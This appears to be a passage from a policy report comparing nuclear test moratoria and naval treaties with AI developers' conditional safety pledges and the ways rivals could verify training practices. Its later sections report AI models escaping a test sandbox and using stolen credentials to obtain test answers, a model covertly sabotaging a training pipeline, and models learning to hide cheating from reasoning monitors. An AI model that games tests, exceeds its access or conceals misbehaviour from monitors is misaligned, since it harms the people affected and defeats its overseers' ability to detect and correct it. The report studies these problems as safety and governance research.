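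Neither government has acted as though the halt were over. In September 2026 Kimball reported that the United States had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The same month, Russia's foreign ministry reaffirmed its moratorium, which Moskva 24's *МИД заявил, что Россия продолжает соблюдать добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания* (2026) dates from 1990. In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov repeated that Russia would respond if testing resumed anywhere, according to Zvezda's *Ульянов*. By early December no country had announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in September 2017, the longest such gap since 1945.

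The United States has also been trying to improve the evidence. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)). The experiment imitated the method China is accused of using, according to Trevithick (2026), *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. That month the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), reported that the American and Chinese governments had been holding quiet talks. In October CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that China had first proposed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. The Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites, according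 to Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), although China still refused talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal.

In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. A detector beside the experiment could show whether a chain reaction had taken place, even if the explosion was too small for seismographs to detect.

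### Why this halt has lasted

Better monitoring is the easiest difference to measure, but it explains only part of the contrast with 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. Monitoring reduces what a country can gain from secret tests. In 1961 the Panofsky panel thought that three or four years of extensive secret testing could give Moscow the lead in warheads. The National Academies' estimates of the gains from small tests, as Liang summarises them, are much lower.

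| Yield of a secret test | What a country could learn |
|---|---|
| Barely above a chain reaction | Whether a weapon is safe in an accident; some questions about computer models and simple fission designs |
| Under 100 tons | Safety, and low-yield fission weapons without the fusion gas that boosts most modern ones |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved designs for compressing the nuclear material, and proof that compact weapons work |

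In the repeated game described at the start, the detection probability needed to deter cheating falls from 0.11 to about 0.03 per period if a cheat's payoff from small tests is 3.5 instead of 5. A low chance of catching a small test may therefore be enough to deter it, provided a tester cannot turn a series of small tests into a large gain.

Computer simulation made it easier to refrain from testing. During the first halt, safety problems and untested designs had accumulated. Since 1993 the United States has studied its warheads with subcritical experiments and computer models instead of nuclear tests, and the laboratory directors report on the warheads' condition every year. In 2024 the head of the warhead agency saw "no technical reasons" to test. This programme had barely begun when China tested in October 1993, so it cannot account for Clinton's decision, but it better explains why later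 presidents never had to reverse it.

The United States already had a lead from past tests in 1993, and that lead gives it a strong reason to want the halt to continue. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that renewed testing would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has more test data and much better computers. Losey (2025, *Experts*) consulted experts who agreed. The lead can explain why Washington holds back but not why its rivals do, since an American lead did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming tests in 1961.

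Russia probably holds back because its position has changed. It inherited the results of more than 700 Soviet tests and a full range of proven weapons, whereas Khrushchev was still trying to catch up. China's restraint is harder to explain. It has the least test data of the three and an arsenal that is growing quickly, so on Hecker's argument it has much to gain from open tests. It may hold back because a Chinese test would also free the United States, Russia and India, which has even less data, to test. It would also anger the non-nuclear states whose support China seeks. If the American accusation is true, China has gained a little data without provoking these reactions.

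The time needed to prepare a test also favours restraint. In 1961 the Soviet Union gained a head start of several months by resuming first. Today the United States would need 24 to 36 months to carry out a test with useful measurements. According to the Congressional Research Service, environmental and safety rules account for more of this delay than engineering does, and a president could waive them by declaring an emergency. Unless that happens, the delay acts as an unofficial notice period that would give rivals time to respond.

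New reasons to test could still arise. The Congressional Research Service reports concern that new American warheads could lead to demands for explosive tests. In November 2026 Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, called for tests to find out how well modern technology would survive a nuclear explosion (Bolt 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*). A thousand past tests help less with that question because most of the electronics in use today did not exist in 1992.

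## Conditional pledges by AI developers, 2023–2026

Each AI developer has announced its own limits and its own terms for dropping them, as the nuclear powers have done since 1992, rather than signing a treaty like the naval ones. The earliest pledges depended only on what a developer's own models could do. Developers then began to make pledges that depended on their rivals' conduct. Some could be loosened if a rival was careless, and others offered restraint only if rivals joined.

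### Pauses and if-then commitments

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer could be confident the others would follow.

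In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, withhold it and similar models from release, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. The developer would also notify the others, directly or through a shared auditor, and they would take the same measures. Work would resume once the developers had analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

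This scheme reverses the logic of an escalator clause. Under Article 21 of the 1930 naval treaty, an outside threat released a party from its limits, whereas here a danger found by one developer would stop all of them. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid testing, and Alaga and Schuett expected some to skip tests because testing takes time. As remedies, they suggested whistleblower programmes or an auditor with investigative powers. They left open how dangerous a result would have to be to require a stop, and which other models would count as similar.

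Developers adopted a less demanding idea, which a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer calls an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. For example, a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would need protection against theft and against users trying to extract the advice. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. By mid-2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks with such commitments, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025.

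Anthropic's framework at the time committed the company to pause deployment and development as needed. OpenAI pledged not to develop a model further if it still scored above "high" on its risk scale after safeguards. A developer that kept such a promise could have to stop while its rivals remained free to continue.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area on four conditions. It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge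 the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, sharing information to support that claim.

| Term | Article 21 of the 1930 naval treaty | OpenAI's clause of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New warships built by a power outside the limits, if they affect a party's security | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Evidence | The party's own opinion, with reasons | "Rigorous" confirmation by OpenAI, with no test defined |
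| Who decides | The party's government | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, on advice; the board can reverse the decision |
| Notice | Notification to the other parties, with no wait | Public acknowledgement, with no wait |
| Limit on the response | None | Safeguards must stay above the rival's |
| What others may do | Increase their own tonnage in proportion | Nothing stated |
| Way back | None | None |

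OpenAI's clause requires stronger evidence than the other and permits a smaller response. If OpenAI took the word "rigorously" seriously, it could not invoke the clause against a secretive rival, because it could neither confirm the rival's safeguards nor show that its own were better. In 1938, by contrast, the naval powers treated Japan's refusal to answer as confirmation.

The condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack to 10%, and four other developers each weaken their safeguards in response, adding one percentage point apiece. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to 14%. The clause also sets no fixed minimum for safeguards, which need only stay stronger than those of the rival that triggered it.

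The description of the trigger also varies. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the trigger as a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one. Other developers can see a release, but they would usually learn of an unreleased model only through a leak, an admission or an accident.

OpenAI also does not need the clause to lower its standards, because it can rewrite the framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, describes the older framework as OpenAI's own approach, which the company will continue to evolve. Unlike the naval powers, which needed one another's consent to amend a treaty, a developer can amend its own policy without a trigger, and the only penalty is to its reputation.

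### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

The October 2024 version had a broader exception, in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the danger would then be small. It could act on a forecast of what a rival would do, and it did not have to keep its safeguards above the rival's. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote set no standard of evidence, notice period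 or procedure for restoring the safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its general promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay a very dangerous model for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. A rival could now release Anthropic from its pledge by being close behind, in Anthropic's judgment, whereas before the rival had to have done something careless.

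Google DeepMind's framework has the loosest terms. The February 2025 version recommends some of its measures for the whole industry, on the ground that they do little good unless everyone takes them, and says that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The condition is inaction by the field rather than a particular act by a rival, and the framework leaves Google to decide when it is met.

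All these clauses depend on capabilities and safeguards, so a training practice could matter only indirectly. OpenAI's examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include reasoning that people can read and rely on. A rival that penalised its model's reasoning in training might lose that safeguard, which could in principle trigger OpenAI's clause. But OpenAI would see only the released model and whatever the rival published about it, and a model that had learned to hide its cheating could look better than an honest one.

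### An offer to stop if others stop

On 4 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company reported that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. If a verification system existed and other leading developers verifiably did the same, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

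Anthropic's pledge is the plainest form of conditional restraint. Anthropic continues by default and stops only after confirming that its rivals have stopped, whereas OpenAI holds back by default and relaxes only after confirming that a rival has been careless. The less developers can verify about each other, the more OpenAI's terms favour restraint and Anthropic's favour racing.

Anthropic defended its default by arguing that a pause by one company would only change who was in front, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. It also recognised much of what a working agreement needs. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Its essay left those terms to later talks with governments, researchers and other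 companies.

### The antitrust obstacle

American developers that tried to negotiate such terms among themselves might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few types without considering the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

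Felstead shows that the antitrust risk grows with the strength of the commitment. If each developer decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact to pause together carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The features that would make a pause hold, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

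Safety may not be an accepted defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might treat catastrophic risks to outsiders differently. But a company's lawyers would have to warn that it could face years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

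This obstacle helps explain the form of the clauses in developers' frameworks. A company that announces on its own how it will respond to its rivals has made no agreement with them, so its legal risk is low, but it has no partner with whom to settle what counts as evidence. Felstead's argument concerns a pause in development. An agreement not to penalise written reasoning would restrict how companies train their models but not which models they sell, so a court would have less reason to treat it as a cut in output. Rivals would still be agreeing on how to make their products, however.

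Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, could take a smaller step by explaining when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits.

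### Pacing the Frontier

A few weeks later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

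A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

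The statement had 1,224 signatures by the next day and more than 1,300 by 4 August, when Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office announced his support. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half of the signatories on that list came from Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind unit. He noted the absence of Elon Musk's xAI.

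OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. Altman also said he had spoken with White House officials about the need to slow development.

The statement commits nobody to anything. The employees asked for the means to slow down later, whereas in 1974 Paul Berg and his colleagues asked other biologists to join them in giving up certain experiments. Some critics thought the statement did too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, wrote that it was "softpedaling" a danger of extinction. Mowshowitz thought the mild wording was deliberate and right, because it let people sign even if they disagreed about whether to slow down.

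The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes differing comments that signatories left on the statement's website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, which is the approach that antitrust law makes hardest.

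### What followed

OpenAI did slow down on its own that summer. Altman said that the break-in had forced it to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework called for halting development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The same day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given, and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

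The pause shows that a developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. But the case was unusual because the harm was public and an outside company had caught it. The 20% cost is a rough measure of what a rival saves by not monitoring.

On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a warning and urged the companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

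OpenAI had moved closer to a conditional proposal by 1 December (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone falls behind, and that common rules would let each developer know what its rivals had to do.

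OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, and published how its own scores had changed over time. A common measure would give the parties something to count, as tonnage did for navies, but developers would have to report it honestly. OpenAI wanted the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, which depends partly on training practices such as not training directly on the model's reasoning. The proposal did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

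### A pledge by researchers

Researchers could also make conditional pledges themselves. A proposal that circulated among people working on AI safety in 2026 would ask staff at five American and two Chinese companies to pledge to stop work on improving AI for a set number of months if enough of their peers made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Organisers would first survey researchers to find a threshold they would accept, then publish running totals of pledges for each company without naming the companies.

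With a threshold, no pledge takes effect until enough people have made one, so nobody would have to go first. This removes much of the fear of holding back while a rival races, which the repeated game described earlier left out. Organisers can easily tell when the threshold is met by counting signatures, though they would have to confirm that each came from a real employee without exposing that person.

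Once the threshold was reached, however, people would still have to stop work, and each would be tempted to leave that to the others. Those who walked out could lose their jobs. Foreign staff in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new employer, and researchers in China could face worse than dismissal. The project's author was looking for someone else to run it.

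The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that a useful threshold is far away. Signing required little of employees, and their companies' leaders approved, yet only about one in ten employees signed at Anthropic and about one in fifty at Google. Those shares count all staff, and researchers probably signed at a higher rate. The companies where participants were hardest to recruit would also matter most. One commenter estimated that developers outside the leading group were only two to five months behind, so a year-long halt would fail unless their staff joined too. The threat to leave also weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because companies can then do without the people who leave.

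### Finke on how restraint ends

Most proposals for limiting AI focus on the limits and are vague about how they would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how they would end, using the example of a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. He surveyed agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, and the environment, and found that none specified what would show that its purpose had been achieved. Their provisions for ending mainly dealt with a party that wanted to leave early.

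Finke uses four criteria to judge possible conditions for relaxing the cap. In order of importance, he ranks them as how well the condition tracks the real danger, how much freedom it leaves to states, how easily the parties can verify it, and its record in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Freedom for states | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
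| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke's ratings are his own judgement, but his reasons are useful. Developers could spend the last months before a fixed date preparing to race, much as weapons laboratories accumulated untested designs during the halt of 1958 to 1961. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. Progress in safety comes closest to what matters, but experts do not agree on how to measure it. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If the parties could not accept the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

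A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke derives the period from the case he thinks most likely to cause a withdrawal, in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the treaty before that country catches up. Finke chooses four months because the fastest construction of any leading facility took about that long, although the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

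The calculation leaves little room for slow detection. If the members notice the construction two months late, they regain their freedom two months after the outsider's data centre is ready. They would still have some protection, because they already have data centres and the outsider would have yet to train its model. The 1936 naval treaty had a wider margin, since the wait was three months and a battleship took three years to build. The method also gives no reassurance about training practices, because a developer can change what it rewards without building anything, and the equivalent notice period might be a few weeks.

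Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build advanced AI, partly because he considers the Washington Naval Treaty relatively successful. The example fits poorly, because that treaty allowed any power to end it by giving notice, and Japan did. He also dates Japan's notice to the end of a 24-year period, but it came less than 13 years after the treaty was signed.

### The Washington Treaty as a warning

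The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, draws the opposite lesson from the same treaty. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before President Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing. It argues that the United States and Britain planned their fleets around naval limits that Japan then abandoned, so the treaty favoured the party willing to leave. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, under which the Soviet Union secretly built a vast weapons programme while others complied. R Street expects AI to combine both dangers, because an honest research programme looks the same as a cheating one and "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage".

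The naval history supports only part of R Street's argument. R Street says Japan built without limits from 1934, but Japan's notice of withdrawal left it bound until the end of 1936, and Britain and the United States invoked their own release from the limits within five months after Japan laid down *Yamato*. Japan left because it objected to the ratio, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the treaty worked in its favour. The strongest naval evidence for R Street's argument is Britain's early commitment to 14-inch guns, which R Street does not mention.

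Tonnage was also a less reliable measure than R Street assumes. Germany and Italy understated the weight of their battleships by thousands of tons, and Britain did not act on the evidence it had. The difficulty of checking even a ship's weight supports R Street's case against signing, but it weakens the claim that AI is fundamentally different from warships.

Advocates of a treaty answer that it could limit computing power, as naval treaties limited tonnage. Finke's cap depends on this measure, which he accepts is imperfect because better data and methods would let models improve under a fixed cap. His four-month exit also meets part of R Street's objection, since an honest party would not stay bound for long after discovering an outsider's advance. But the exit does not address undetected cheating by a member, which happened under the Biological Weapons Convention.

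The two sides also disagree about what a country loses if its rival gets ahead. R Street sees any American limit as a chance for China to catch up. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes losing control of AI as a danger to Americans and Chinese alike. If that danger is large, a rival gains less from a secret lead and has less reason to cheat. R Street's caution makes sense if the danger is small.

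The outcome of the May summit was consistent with R Street's position. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the US and China agreed to an official dialogue on AI, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a protocol on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups.

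## What rivals can learn about how an AI model was trained

Rivals can estimate the size of a training run from the chips and electricity it needs, and they can test how a model behaves once its developer releases it. But a training practice, such as penalising a model's written reasoning, leaves almost no evidence outside the company. R Street's complaint that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage is therefore only partly right.

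### Evidence outside the company

Developers measure a training run in operations, the single additions and multiplications that chips perform. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ of them a second in training. A run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore take 100,000 of these chips about four months, and the chips and their cooling would draw around 140 megawatts. Someone has to make the chips, build the data centre and connect it to the grid, and satellites can photograph the result. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls this kind of activity moderately transparent in *Proving the Negative* (2026). But a photograph of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training one large model, training several small ones or answering customers' questions.

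Companies already test each other's released models. Alignment researchers at Anthropic ran several developers' models through simulated laboratory work and found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly undermined a training pipeline. Such tests detect only what the tester thinks to look for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for that ability did not yet exist. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI researchers have reported an increase in what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside its assigned task.

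Even an accurate description of a model's behaviour does not settle what caused it. Outsiders have drawn different conclusions about the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Redwood Research took o3's willingness to write down its intention to misbehave as a sign that OpenAI had kept the reasoning out of training. The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* calls o3's reasoning obfuscated, notes that OpenAI never explained why, and strongly suspects that something in the training caused it. A rival company would be in much the same position as these outsiders, since several developers show users only a summary of their models' reasoning.

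Developers publish some information about training, but it seldom shows rivals how a model was rewarded. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that draw on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, but not which behaviour earned a reward or whether the grader could read the model's working. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores developers on openness, gives Google a point for naming the programs that collect web pages, which doesn't reveal the rewards either. Developers can also fail to publish what they promised. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities and limitations.

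The remaining sources are departing staff, whistleblowers and spies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak from an AI laboratory even if its security matched that of Los Alamos. Leaks spread techniques better than they prove compliance. An engineer can take a useful method to a new employer, but she cannot vouch that none of her former colleagues let a grader read the model's reasoning.

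### A breach the developer did not intend

Even an honest developer may not know the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. In that run, mentioned at the start of this report, the model cheated more while writing about it less.

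A rough calculation from figures in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how relying on the model's reasoning could mislead an observer. Suppose the model cheated 100 times on a set of tasks at the start of the run, and that cheating then rose by 26%, as suspicious solutions did. At the start, it would have mentioned 89 cheats and hidden 11. By the end, it would have mentioned 80 and hidden 46. A monitor that counted only the cheats the model mentioned would have recorded a fall of about a tenth, while cheating rose by a quarter and hidden cheating quadrupled. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have recorded a 61% fall.

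Google could identify the cause because it had a second, comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning. In that run, cheating came up in the reasoning about as often at the end as at the beginning. No rival could have made that comparison. If Google had released the affected model, outside testers would have had only its cleaner reasoning as evidence.

A technical error at Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the reasoning samples in Claude Mythos Preview's training to the reward. Redwood Research reports that the same error had already affected two released models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Until the error was noticed, Anthropic could have told its rivals in good faith, but wrongly, that the reasoning was not exposed to the reward. Rivals learned of the error only because Anthropic disclosed it.

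Redwood Research estimates that one person inside the company should have been able to find the error in a few hours, for instance by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the grader received. If 8% of samples contain an error, the chance that it appears in none of 100 random samples is about 1 in 4,000. A separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Reading 100 samples would have caught that one at most 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching an error that affects one sample in 10,000 requires about 30,000 samples. For such cases, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test in which engineers change only the reasoning and check whether the reward changes.

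In the repeated game described earlier, deterring a cheat that keeps part of its advantage after discovery required a 44% chance of detection per period. An inspector who reads 100 random samples from each generation of models has at least that chance of finding any fault that affects about 0.6% or more of the samples. So a modest inspection could deter a large breach, provided that the inspector is inside the company, sees the real training records and can report to the other parties.

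### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access to a developer's internal systems or staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, gradually gained this kind of access. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews (METR 2025). By March 2026 it could read the unredacted version of a later report, and it assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for each kind of redaction were justified (METR 2026).

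In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. He called this the key step towards being able to verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic said it would go first.

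Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun this work. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR staff received company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, which both have less access and less freedom to publish than METR. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

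OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study models' inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. According to METR's list of publications, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had already spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour and found several new weaknesses.

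### What METR could publish

The fullest result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

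METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many test scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

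Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could speed up other developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR added that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

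The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it still thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No outsider could have made that comparison from the public report, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it.

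### Whether a rival could rely on the reports

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and its people are too close to the companies they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared office that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Amodei had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike METR, those supervisors work for a government, and the bank cannot ask them to leave.

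METR's record answers part of this criticism. METR wrote of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and objected particularly to the weight the company had put on a survey of its own staff (METR (2026)). Redwood Research also credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying that the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had been exposed to its graders. This apparently happened because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid it. Outside review can therefore reveal a training practice, at least when the company cooperates. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from its published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

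Rivals face another difficulty that Gyges does not raise. Anthropic withheld the evidence because it could help other developers, but a promise of conditional restraint has to convince those same developers. They receive the conclusion without that evidence and must decide whether to trust the people who reached it. A Chinese developer, for example, would have to trust an American nonprofit's account of an American company.

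One way around this is for the same evaluator to work inside both companies, as METR now does at Anthropic and OpenAI. It could hold both to the same standard and tell each only whether the other had complied, without sharing records. But the evaluator would have both companies' secrets, which would make it an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

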